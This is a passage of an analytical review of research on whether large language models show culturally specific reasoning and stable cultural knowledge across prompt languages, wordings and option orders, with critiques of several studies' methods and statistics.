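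The tests also had few items. By Sun and Wang's count, the three questionnaires had 21 items between them, the attribution task had 12 stories, and the tasks on syllogisms and change had four items each. A hundred runs of four syllogisms measure very precisely how a model handles those four, but not whether it would handle a fifth the same way. And if all the syllogisms were valid but implausible, as Dolan describes them, a model that was simply more inclined to answer "no" in Chinese would produce the same result. Norenzayan and colleagues had met this problem with Korean students, who were more reluctant overall to call arguments valid.

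### The attempt to repeat the result

Sun and Wang tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). They wrote longer tests, set the temperature to 0, and asked for a reason with every answer. In the table below, a positive *d* means scores were higher in Chinese.

| Experiment | Items per language | Average effect of language (*d*) | Models with a significant effect (*d*) |
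|---|---|---|---|
| Will the situation improve? | 60 | 0.045 | DeepSeek (0.20), Qwen (0.14) |
| Attribution | 30 stories, four ratings each | 0.021 | Qwen (0.54), GPT (−0.19), ERNIE (−0.17) |
| Syllogisms | 30 | 0.000 | None |
| How will a relationship develop? | 30 | −0.004 | GPT (0.21), Kimi (−0.24) |

They also repeated the circle task with four pictures, including one from the original study. Only ERNIE chose differently in the two languages. This was their closest repetition of the original experiment, and the result matched the original for one of the two model families.

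In the first experiment, adding a sentence to the story affected the models' estimates far more than changing the language did. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with a sentence about people's capacity for change, such as "People often grow, adapt, and change as time passes". The added sentence raised the estimated chance of improvement by 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, a *d* of about 2.1. Sun and Wang concluded that the tendencies in the original study were fragile and depended on the particular model and task, and that no model they tested had a stable cultural orientation.

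Sun and Wang also objected that Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their test items or prompts, so nobody could repeat the study exactly. They added that most of the items came from published scales, which the models might have seen in training. But remembering a question would not by itself make a model answer differently in two languages. The model would also have to connect Chinese with the answers that the literature reports for Chinese people. By Sun and Wang's own account, the attribution task used unpublished material, and the effect appeared there too.

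*Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the criticism because, in its view, the criticism neither clarified the original study nor challenged its conclusions strongly enough. Lu, Song and Zhang appear not to have published a reply.

### Problems with the repetition

Sun and Wang wrote new items because the originals were unavailable, and some of the new items measure something different. Their first experiment was meant to replace the three questionnaires on collectivism. Its sample item describes two people in a disagreement and asks how likely their relationship is to improve. The answer shows what change a person expects, but it doesn't reveal whether they think people should stick with their group. The null result in this experiment therefore provides little evidence about social orientation.

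The effect of the extra sentence is also weaker evidence of fragility than its size suggests. A sentence in the story stating that people often change is a reason to expect improvement, so a model that raises its estimate is using relevant information. The model could also have copied the worked example in the sample prompt, which gave 0.7 as the right rating in response to the same sentence and explained that people grow and change.

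The same sample prompt told the models not to make assumptions about unstated details, such as cultural background, and to choose the neutral rating if a story did not contain enough detail to judge a statement. These instructions would suppress the effect the experiment was designed to detect, so one would expect a null result wherever they appeared. They may not have appeared in every experiment, since the sample prompt mixes a 0-to-1 probability scale with a seven-point agreement scale.

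A more basic problem with the attribution experiment is that Sun and Wang asked the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had already found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so the instruction should shrink the gap between the two languages. Sun and Wang also report a single average difference for each model. If that average pools agreement with statements about character and agreement with statements about circumstances, a rise in one and an equal fall in the other would cancel out.

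In the syllogism experiment, the models answered about 40% of the knowledge questions and 34% of the reasoning questions correctly. These were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have got half of them right. Models of this generation could solve much harder logic problems, so the questions or the answer key were probably flawed. We can therefore learn little about culture by comparing the two scores.

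A non-significant result also does not prove that language had no effect. On the relationship items, GPT's and Gemini's average ratings were both 0.23 points higher in Chinese. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if language made no difference, was 0.017 for GPT and 0.090 for Gemini. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, only GPT counts as sensitive to language, although the two gaps are the same size.

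The overall averages are harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, the gap between languages was 0.0053 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a *p*-value of 0.15. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.0037 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.002 to 0.013. The upper end corresponds to a *d* of about 0.1. If the answers can be treated as independent, the experiment rules out all but a very small average effect for these models on these items.

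An average over eight models can hide large differences between them. In the attribution experiment, the mean change across all eight models was 0.02 points, but Qwen's ratings rose by 0.57 in Chinese while GPT's and ERNIE's fell by about 0.18. Qwen's users would therefore get noticeably different ratings in the two languages.

Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than either team drew. Lu, Song and Zhang have evidence that two models from 2023 and 2024 shifted in the expected direction on a small set of items. Sun and Wang have good evidence that switching a current model from English to Chinese does not always produce this shift. Sun and Wang did not test the older versions, so the effect may have been real and then shrunk as developers changed their training.

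Other results suggest that the effect of prompt language depends on the model version. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers with survey answers from China and the United States. GPT-5 and DeepSeek stayed close to the American answers even when prompted in Chinese. GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers changed with the language of the prompt, and GPT-4 came closer to the Chinese answers when asked in English. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's dimensions. GPT's scores differed significantly between English and Chinese on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek's on long-term orientation and acceptance of unequal power. For most other models and dimensions, the language of the prompt made no significant difference.

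### GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks

Hu and colleagues set out to separate the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of the country where a model was made. They used an American model, GPT-4o, and a Chinese one, ERNIE 4.5, with image generators from OpenAI and Baidu for two drawing tasks. Each model did eight tasks in both languages, four on cognitive style and four on emotion. Earlier research on emotion had found that Americans more often want to feel excited and East Asians more often want to feel calm.

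The results for the story about the late colleague best fitted the human pattern. Averaged over both models, explanations based on the individual were slightly weaker in Chinese (4.68 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.23), and explanations based on the group or situation were slightly stronger (3.05 against 2.93, *d* = 0.34). On categorisation, where the models chose which two of three things go together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, the averages were almost identical in the two languages.

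The separate results for each model look rather different from the averages.

| Measure | Human pattern predicts | ERNIE 4.5: Chinese / English | GPT-4o: Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects mentioned in a scene | More in Chinese | 11.56 / 13.06 | 8.57 / 8.75 |
| Lateness explained by the individual | Less in Chinese | 4.66 / 4.84 | 4.70 / 4.65 |
| Pairing by relationship (seagull and sky) | More in Chinese | 5.30 / 6.78 | 8.90 / 7.30 |
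| Ideal frequency of excitement | Less in Chinese | 4.36 / 4.93 | 3.89 / 4.11 |
| Ideal frequency of calm | More in Chinese | 4.83 / 5.00 | 4.61 / 4.87 |

On categorisation, GPT-4o moved in the expected direction and ERNIE moved about as far in the opposite one, so two large effects cancelled out to give a null average. In the attribution task, the only significant change was in ERNIE's explanations based on the individual. Hu and colleagues call the result for scene descriptions a "cultural reversal" because English prompts produced more of the background detail that psychologists associate with East Asia. But this effect, too, came almost entirely from ERNIE, and GPT-4o's difference was not significant.

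Longer descriptions also tend to mention more objects, whatever the writer's habits of attention, and Hu and colleagues suggest that English prompts produce wordier answers. Wordiness would also explain why the model used more words for both excitement and calm in English when asked an open question about its ideal state. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classified the style of image captions instead of counting objects, and found that Japanese captions were more often holistic than English ones. GPT-4o's Spanish captions had about the same mix of styles as its English ones. Caption style also depended on the images, with 67.6% of captions holistic on a Japanese dataset.

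When asked about calm in English, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating, 5, in all hundred runs. Hu and colleagues call this "service persona camouflage". They think that training on human preferences taught the model to sound positive about every pleasant feeling, which hid any underlying cultural difference. Whatever the cause, a questionnaire can't detect a preference between excitement and calm in a model that gives both nearly full marks.

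From these mixed results they argue that models have a "machine culture" of their own, meaning regularities in output that arise from training and use, without the beliefs and mental habits that culture gives people. These regularities blend several human cultures and shift unpredictably with the prompt. This description fits their data better than the idea that a model becomes culturally Chinese when prompted in Chinese. But it doesn't predict which way a model will shift on a new task, and almost any inconsistent set of results would fit it.

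The evidence also has limits. There was only one developer per country, so differences between GPT-4o and ERNIE may reflect the companies, OpenAI and Baidu, rather than their countries. Each task had a single prompt. Other language models scored the drawings and descriptions, with instructions in the same language as the original prompt. The gap between languages, at least for drawings (10.71 extra objects in Chinese, 8.91 in English), could therefore come partly from how the scoring model counts in each language. No human checked a sample of these scores.

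Hu and colleagues, like Sun and Wang, take inconsistency across tasks as evidence against cultural cognition in models, but people are not fully consistent either. The Taiwanese students who read about the two murders leaned towards character, contrary to the prediction for East Asians, and the fish cartoons gave a different result from the moving shapes. It would be unfair to expect more consistency from a model than psychologists have found in people, although ERNIE's reversal on categorisation is larger and stranger than these human exceptions.

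### When language and nationality point in different directions

If a prompt in Chinese affects a model by cueing Chinese culture, an English prompt that mentions China should shift its answers in the same direction. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, tested the two cues separately. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who has no energy and finds it hard to concentrate. Each model rated, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely it was to recommend a therapist. The message was in English or Chinese, and the prompt told the model to answer like someone who had grown up in China or in the United States.

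GPT-4o's average likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese. Its rating of the depression was also slightly higher in English, at 68.2 against 66.7. But naming China instead of the United States raised that rating from 66.3 to 68.6, so the Chinese language and the Chinese background had opposite effects on it. In DeepSeek-V3, both cues lowered the recommendation score. Using Chinese instead of English lowered it from 70 to 46, and naming China instead of the United States lowered it from 65 to 52.

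For the rating of depression, the language is plausibly a surface cue, since the friend has the same symptoms whichever language the prompt uses. The recommendation is harder to judge because the stigma and cost of seeing a therapist differ between countries. A model could reasonably consider the friend's country, which the prompt stated, when making it.

DeepSeek rated the depression at 40 in all 200 of its Chinese runs. Its English ratings averaged 62.9, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The 23-point gap is large enough to matter to a user, but the effect size (*d* of about 9) is so large mostly because the runs varied little. The experiment used only one message, so it is unknown whether the pattern would hold for a friend who described insomnia or grief.

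In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas across ten countries, about matters such as arranged marriage and whether to challenge a manager. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). To isolate the effect of language, he compared prompts in English with prompts in the user's own language, naming the user's country in both.

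Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language (*p* = 0.017), and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist (*p* = 0.034). GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but this was not significant (*p* = 0.097). That shift is about two thirds the size of Gemini's, so Jeripity Venkata's conclusion that GPT-5.4 responds to the stated country regardless of language is too strong. After correcting for three tests, no *p*-value stays below 0.05, although Claude's comes very close.

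When the prompt already stated the country, its language had little additional effect, and the direction of that effect varied between models. The scores are rough because the two scoring models' ratings correlated at only 0.575, and those models may score advice in Hindi differently from the same advice in English.

### Possible causes

Lu, Song and Zhang did not vary the training text, so their experiment could not test whether cultural patterns in it caused the difference between the languages.

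Waight, Yang and colleagues varied the language of the prompt in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), but they studied politics rather than styles of reasoning. They started with CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

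The team then took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on such news. They picked this model because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media before, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the time its answer to a question in Chinese about Chinese politics was more favourable to the government than the original model's. After 64,000, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. This is direct evidence that adding training text in one language can change a model's answers in that language.

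The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Such transfer between languages may be one reason why changing the language of a prompt often has only a small effect.

Commercial developers don't let outsiders retrain their models in this way, so the team compared those models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine human annotators, who did not know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov reports figures for individual models ranging from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. In a comparison of 37 countries, models also described the government more favourably in the local language than in English if the country's press was less free. This comparison is correlational, but together with the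 Llama experiment it makes the training text a likely cause.

These gaps are much larger and more regular than anything Sun and Wang found. This may be because people write very different things about Xi Jinping in Chinese and in English, but may write similar things about whether two quarrelling friends will make up. If so, the prompt's language should matter most on subjects that people write about differently in the two languages. This is a guess, because no experiment described here has tested the same models on both political questions and reasoning tasks under the same prompts.

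The *Nature* results also make it harder to say what "culture" means, because what people publish in Chinese depends on what they think, what censors delete and what state media print. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* says that Chinese text reflects decades of censorship as well as ordinary cultural influences, such as habits of humour and indirectness and the styles of local platforms like WeChat and Weibo. A model that answers like its Chinese training data may therefore give different answers from those most people in China would give in private.

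A more mundane cause is translation. Hu and colleagues' English story is about a coworker called "Z" who "consistently" shows up late at a company. In the Chinese version he is called Xiao Li, is "often" late, and works in a *danwei*, a word for a workplace that many readers associate with the state sector. Someone consistently late seems more likely to be careless by nature than someone often late. This could raise explanations by character in English even if culture had no effect, and the difference is only 0.06 points. The wording would not explain why GPT-4o hardly changed.

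The message about depression may have a similar flaw. The English says that the friend has no "energy", but the Chinese uses *lìqi*, which usually means physical strength. Two bilingual speakers checked and accepted the translation for Jia and colleagues, but the Chinese might still suggest tiredness rather than low mood slightly more than the English does.

Researchers can check whether translation has changed a prompt's meaning by having someone translate it back without seeing the original. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* used this check when comparing how seven models rate humans and AI. The models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI in English but showed no difference in Chinese. However, the Chinese phrase was closer in meaning to "considerate", so the wording might explain the gap. There was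 also a smaller difference between the languages in ratings of intrinsic worth (*p* = 0.049), where the check had found the wording equivalent.

The country where a model was made might matter too. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, gave standard psychological scales to two versions each of ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. The American and Chinese models largely reflected the values and thinking styles of the cultures their training data came from. In two further studies with people, matching the user's culture with the model's made creative solutions to local problems more useful, though not more novel.

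Hu and colleagues found no such order in their newer models. In the drawings of success, the American image generator produced more excitement and the Chinese one more calm, as the human research would predict. But GPT-4o preferred relational pairs more than ERNIE did, and ERNIE rated both individual and collective explanations of lateness higher than GPT-4o did. In Sun and Wang's first experiment, the Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates of improvement than the American ones (*d* = 0.17), and the other experiments found no difference by origin. The questionnaires may partly explain the disagreement. A model could reproduce the expected national profile on a scale about group loyalty, where the subject is obvious, without showing it on a question about seagulls, where the subject is not.

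Origin is also hard to separate from language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the training text, the languages a model must support, and the rules for moderating its answers. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may influence it more than they influence a model that serves many languages. When a Chinese model answers in Chinese and an American model answers in English, all of these influences differ at once.

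The remaining candidate is preference training, the second round of training. It could reduce prompt-language effects by teaching a model the same polite, balanced manner in every language, or increase them if raters in different countries reward different answers. Hu and colleagues infer a reduction from ERNIE's identical ratings, but they tested only finished models. Identical ratings could also come from a badly suited scale, or from ordinary training text in which people nearly always speak well of feeling calm. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same bilingual items before and after preference training and checking whether the gap between the languages narrows.

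## What it would take for a model to hold stable cultural knowledge

Stable cultural knowledge would require robustness to rewording, coherence across topics, and consistency across languages. For example, if a model answers that people in Turkey usually take off their shoes when they enter a home, it should give that answer however the user words the question. Its answers about Turkish hosts and guests should fit with this custom, and it should describe the custom the same way in Turkish and Korean as in English. A model could meet any of these conditions without the others. It could also meet all three and still be wrong, because it could give the same false answer every time.

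A model doesn't need values of its own to hold stable cultural knowledge. An anthropologist may be able to predict how the people of a village will judge a broken promise, even if she would judge it quite differently herself. Researchers can check a model's answer to "How important is religion to people in Turkey?" against a survey, whereas "How important is religion?" calls for an opinion. A model whose opinion changes with every prompt may still have accurate knowledge of what people in Turkey think. Most of the evidence on stability comes from opinion questions.

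### Five models and 180 survey questions

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind using surveys to find out which culture a model resembles. Stability means the resemblance survives changes to the test that don't alter its meaning. Extrapolability means agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means a prompt can make the model answer like people from a given culture. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from around 2024.

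Researchers tested stability with 180 opinion questions that had four-point answer scales and survey results from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the countries' answers.

One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model reaches 0.114 if it moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. The yardstick is also small because it measures the spread among countries, and people within a country disagree far more than national averages do. The result therefore doesn't show that a model is less consistent than a person. But a researcher who finds a model closer to Japan than to Brazil might find the opposite after reversing the order of the options.

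Khan and colleagues also tested the preferences models show when making a decision. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models rated 600 pairs, 100 for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, under varying instructions. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences about long-term orientation (0.77 by the team's measure) and almost none on those about power distance, or how far people accept unequal power (0.015). Giving the model the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach made a significant difference on three of the six dimensions.

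These changes are not as clearly irrelevant as the order of a list. Once a model has written down reasons, it generates the rating partly from them, and a career coach may look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions of every letter, the test also depends on how it portrays a collectivist applicant.

To test extrapolability, the team divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model fill in Hofstede's questionnaire as a person from each of its countries. They grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then again by only some of them. With few dimensions, the groupings matched the full one hardly better than chance. The same was true of the real survey data, and the models' answers were if anything more coherent than the human ones. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability people have, since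 you can't predict much about a country's attitude to long-term planning from how individualist it is.

To test steerability, the models were told which country to answer for, and their answers were compared with people's real answers. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94.

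The lower ratio is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. If national averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two of them typically differ by about 0.16 on a question (√2 × 0.114). One person's answer could easily differ from their own country's average by 0.3, almost twice as much, so a real Turkish respondent might do no better than the models did. The ratio of 6.14, however, seems too high, because six times 0.16 is nearly the whole length of the scale, and models that answered at random would have scored only two to three. Unless the two figures come from different calculations, an error in reading or scaling the answers may have contributed.

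A questionnaire can also produce an opinion that the model would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries and reported that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included a neutral option.

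### Newer models

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, in 30 versions that varied the tone of the prompt and its description of the respondent. In 49 of 117 usable cases (42%), the combined variation in a model's answers across versions and repeated runs was greater than the spread between models. This happened on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the group, although the researchers could not measure random variation in Claude's answers.

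The ratio penalises agreement between models. If all twelve give nearly the same answer, a tiny change in one model's answer counts as a failure. Individual results also need careful interpretation. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude gave a different number from its reference answer in 25 of 29 other versions. But the scale had ten points and the standard deviation was 1.23, so most of these changes were probably small.

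In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) used 224 short scenarios in which a model must choose between two acceptable actions, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom. Translating the scenarios into Russian moved the scores of eleven models by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied more with the model's role in the scenario (advising, acting, choosing for someone or judging someone's behaviour), by about 0.3 for GPT-5 and about 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each role had its own scenarios, so some of that variation must come from differences between the scenarios.

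The small effect of language may be an artifact of option order. The options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or freer option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the team could classify automatically. A model that tended to pick the second option would look consistently progressive in both languages. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a larger effect. The value profiles of eight models, including GPT-5.5, shifted by about 0.20 between Korean and English on 18 dilemmas. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), profiles from different questionnaire languages correlated at 0.954 or more, but the correlation would stay high even if a change of language raised every score by the same amount.

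Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, made the most useful comparison because they applied the same changes to questions of fact and questions of opinion. The factual questions included school science and a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge. When the team paraphrased the instructions, a model's most common answer made up 94% of its answers on factual questions and 89% on opinion questions. Consistency seemed to fall much further when they shuffled the options, to 49% and 33%. These figures are so low that the team may have compared the letters the models chose instead of the options themselves, which would count a model as inconsistent for choosing the same option in a new position.

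### The same facts in every language

In *MAKIEVAL* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues had seven models write about 50 words on everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner. They used 13 languages and collected 500 texts for each prompt. A program picked out items such as dishes, books and songs and matched them to Wikidata, a database in which an item has the same ID in every language. The overlap between two prompt languages is the number of items the model named in both, divided by the number it named in either. It averaged about 0.2 for the three larger models and between 0.11 and 0.18 for the four smaller ones.

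If a model names equally many items in two languages, an overlap of 0.2 means that a third of each list also appears on the other. That is less than one might expect if the model drew on a single store of facts. But the team doesn't report the overlap between two batches in the *same* language, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to language. Dumplings in English and noodle soup in Turkish are also consistent answers, since the prompt asked for one dinner, not everything people in China eat. For books in the United States, one set of 500 English texts mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times, although the model that wrote them had certainly learned of other American novels.

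Yes-or-no questions come closer to testing knowledge. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) uses them to test models on communities that live on both sides of a border, asking each question three times at temperature zero. In English, GPT gave the same answer all three times to 98.0% of the questions, while DeepSeek in Chinese did so for only 71.7%. Where a model had been consistent, asking for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" changed just 3 of 331 answers. In Khan and colleagues' test, which asked for opinions rather than facts, the order of the options had often changed the answers.

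A model can also be consistent across languages without knowing much about the culture. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* asked GPT-5 Hofstede's questions about "the average person", with and without naming a country. The table compares GPT-5's scores with Hofstede's for two countries.

| Dimension | United States | China | GPT-5 in English | GPT-5 in Chinese | GPT-5 in English, "from China" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
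| Power distance | 40 | 80 | 22.5 | 10.75 | 85.5 |
| Individualism | 91 | 20 | 85 | 81.5 | −6 |
| Masculinity | 62 | 66 | 65.75 | 53.5 | 57 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 30 | 26.25 | 30 | 75 |
| Long-term orientation | 26 | 87 | 45.25 | 52 | 41 |
| Indulgence | 68 | 24 | 78.5 | 58.75 | −8.75 |

GPT-5's total difference from the United States across all six dimensions was 76.75 points when prompted in English and 98.5 in Chinese, while its total difference from China was more than 200 in both languages. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) likewise found GPT-5 closest to the United States among six countries. The prompt's language had a larger effect on GPT-4.1, whose distance from China fell from 240 in English to 89.25 in Chinese. GPT-4o's distance from China fell only from 215.5 to 186, so it was still closer to the United States.

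GPT-5's consistency may not be the better behaviour here. The question doesn't specify where the average person lives, and someone who asks it in Chinese may well mean China.

Explicit cultural framing, here telling GPT-5 in English that it was an average person from China, changed its scores a lot. Its power distance score came close to China's. Its individualism and indulgence scores moved in the right direction but overshot, ending below zero on a scale meant to run from 0 to 100. Its uncertainty avoidance score moved away from China's, and its score on long-term orientation, where China scores very high, hardly changed. This looks like a caricature that exaggerates the best-known contrast and gets others wrong, but the scoring formula makes the exaggeration look worse, because a one-point change in the average answer to a single question moves the individualism score by 35 points.

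*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that models matched countries well on the most salient values but poorly on trust in institutions and on democratic process. A model's agreement with a country on a prominent topic is therefore weak evidence that it knows the country's views on other topics.

### The argument from instability

One could turn these results into an argument that models know nothing about culture:

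1. Knowledge survives changes that have no bearing on the question.
2. Models' answers about culture do not survive such changes.
3. Therefore, models have no cultural knowledge.

Khan and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from narrow tests, but they add that their work does not show such tests to be fundamentally invalid.

The first premise is only roughly true of people. As Didenko and colleagues note, survey researchers have found that people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. Bilingual people may answer differently in their two languages, though the evidence for this frame switching is disputed. Nobody concludes from such effects that people are ignorant of their own culture. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites research in which models' sensitivity to the phrasing of survey questions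 mirrored human biases.

This objection has limits, because human inconsistency about opinions doesn't excuse a model's inconsistency about facts. A Turk still knows the custom about shoes when a list of options is reversed. Models can also be inconsistent in ways that people are not. Didenko and colleagues describe work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include statements for and against the same trait, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree more with one kind agree less with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other (+0.61 to +0.81). The models' scores therefore mostly reflected a general tendency to agree.

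Whether the second premise holds depends on how the prompt is changed and what the question is. Kamal and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for factual questions and found that models' answers stayed fairly consistent, but not perfectly consistent, even on school science. If any inconsistency ruled out knowledge, these models would have no knowledge of science either. It makes more sense to treat robustness as a matter of degree.

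Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if a model's answers revealed everything it has learned. A poor questionnaire can fail to elicit some of that knowledge. In Nguyen and Ahmad's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B refused in all 30 versions to say how justifiable abortion is. Those refusals don't show whether it has learned how people in Nigeria or Sweden answer.

The more important gap in the argument is that a model may know the values of many cultures without holding any itself. If it has no view on whether children should obey their parents, and a researcher makes it choose, its answer may depend on something as trivial as the order of the options. This would produce the kind of instability that Khan and colleagues measured, even in a model that could correctly state what people in Pakistan and France think. The steerability test is relevant to knowledge, because the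 model must give a particular country's answers, but its ratios are doubtful. Unstable answers to factual questions about named groups would be better evidence for the argument. DeepSeek's 71.7% in Chinese is evidence of this kind, though it comes from one model in one language on a specialised subject.

### Characters and perspectives

The argument from instability also assumes that a model is a single respondent, which should have one set of opinions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) disagree in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as improvising a character from the prompt and the conversation, without settling on one in advance. Many characters fit the conversation at any point, and each new word rules some of them out.

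They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot just gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits its answers equally well.

On this view, a model can praise harmony in one conversation and independence in another without contradicting itself, because it is playing two characters. Shanahan and colleagues also suggest a way to tell invention from error. A model that is making something up gives widely varying answers when the user regenerates the reply, while one that has stored false information keeps giving the same answer. So a model that invents a Turkish wedding custom should invent a different one next time. But a constant answer does not always come from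 stored information about the world. ERNIE's identical top ratings for calm, for example, may only reflect a tendency to describe pleasant feelings favorably. Shanahan and colleagues were also describing models before preference training, and they say it is unclear how that training affects their account.

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) make the related proposal that a model holds many perspectives and the prompt brings out one of them. Their metaphor comes from quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in a superposition, or combination, of states until a measurement leaves it in one. A perspective need not belong to a character, since an automatic log file has one too. No prompt is neutral, because even the choice of language favours some perspectives over others.

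To test the idea, Kovač and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on ten personal values after a chat about chess or grammar, after a Wikipedia paragraph on jazz or gospel, or with the questions laid out as computer code. The chats and the layouts significantly shifted all ten values, and the music paragraphs shifted nine. Benevolence, for example, was lower when the question came as C++ code than in a chat. Statistical significance means little here, because the scores in each setting varied only with 50 shuffles of the answer options. But many of the shifts were also larger than the changes that human studies found in people over eight years of early adulthood.

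This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had no fixed values. It doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 had fixed knowledge, because nobody checked whether a paragraph about jazz also changed the model's answers about the values of people in Japan. The metaphor is compatible with such knowledge and arguably requires it, because a model could not adopt a recognisably Japanese perspective without some information from its training, accurate or clichéd, about how people in Japan write and think.

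### Stored or rebuilt

A model generates its cultural explanations afresh each time, including the correct ones, but it can still draw on stored information. A pocket calculator has no record that 17 × 23 is 391, yet it always gets that result because it follows a fixed procedure. Similarly, a chatbot that hosts a game of twenty questions stores no secret object, but it needs many stored facts about objects, such as that a violin is smaller than a piano, to keep its answers consistent.

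Cultural knowledge can therefore be both stored and rebuilt. The important question is which parts of the prompt the rebuilt answer depends on. Suppose a user asks why a guest in Ankara left his shoes at the door. If the model gives the same explanation in English and Turkish, in a chat and a questionnaire, and whatever the order of the options, it is probably drawing on something it learned about Turkey. If it gives the explanation only in Turkish, it may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it in English, or it may have learned only that certain words tend to follow others in Turkish text. Researchers have trouble distinguishing these two cases with questionnaires, which is one reason they also look for stored information in a model's internal activity.

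A model may also have stored a cliché. If GPT-5 scored Chinese individualism below zero in every language and under every wording, its answer would be stable but wrong.

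## Cultural knowledge inside the model

A model may answer a question about a culture wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. A better prompt may bring out unused knowledge, but missing knowledge requires new training text. To tell the two problems apart, researchers read and alter the numbers that a model computes between receiving a prompt and answering it. Outside researchers can do this only with models that anyone can download, so most of what they know about models' internal workings comes from models much smaller than the leading chatbots.

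### The explicit–implicit gap

A model can contain a local fact and still not use it when the language of the question is the only cue to the place. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the colour of pumpkins. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and Japanese people often say pumpkins are green even when asked in English. GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese, but "green" when the question mentions Japan.

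They call the difference the explicit–implicit gap, meaning how much better a model fits a culture when the prompt names it than when only the language points to it. To measure it, they wrote or collected about 12,000 questions on names, cities, food and customs, with versions for Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. Each question had two options. One asks "In which city do I most likely live?" and offers Chicago and Istanbul. For Turkey, the gap is

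gap = P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" + question in English) − P(local answer | question in Turkish)

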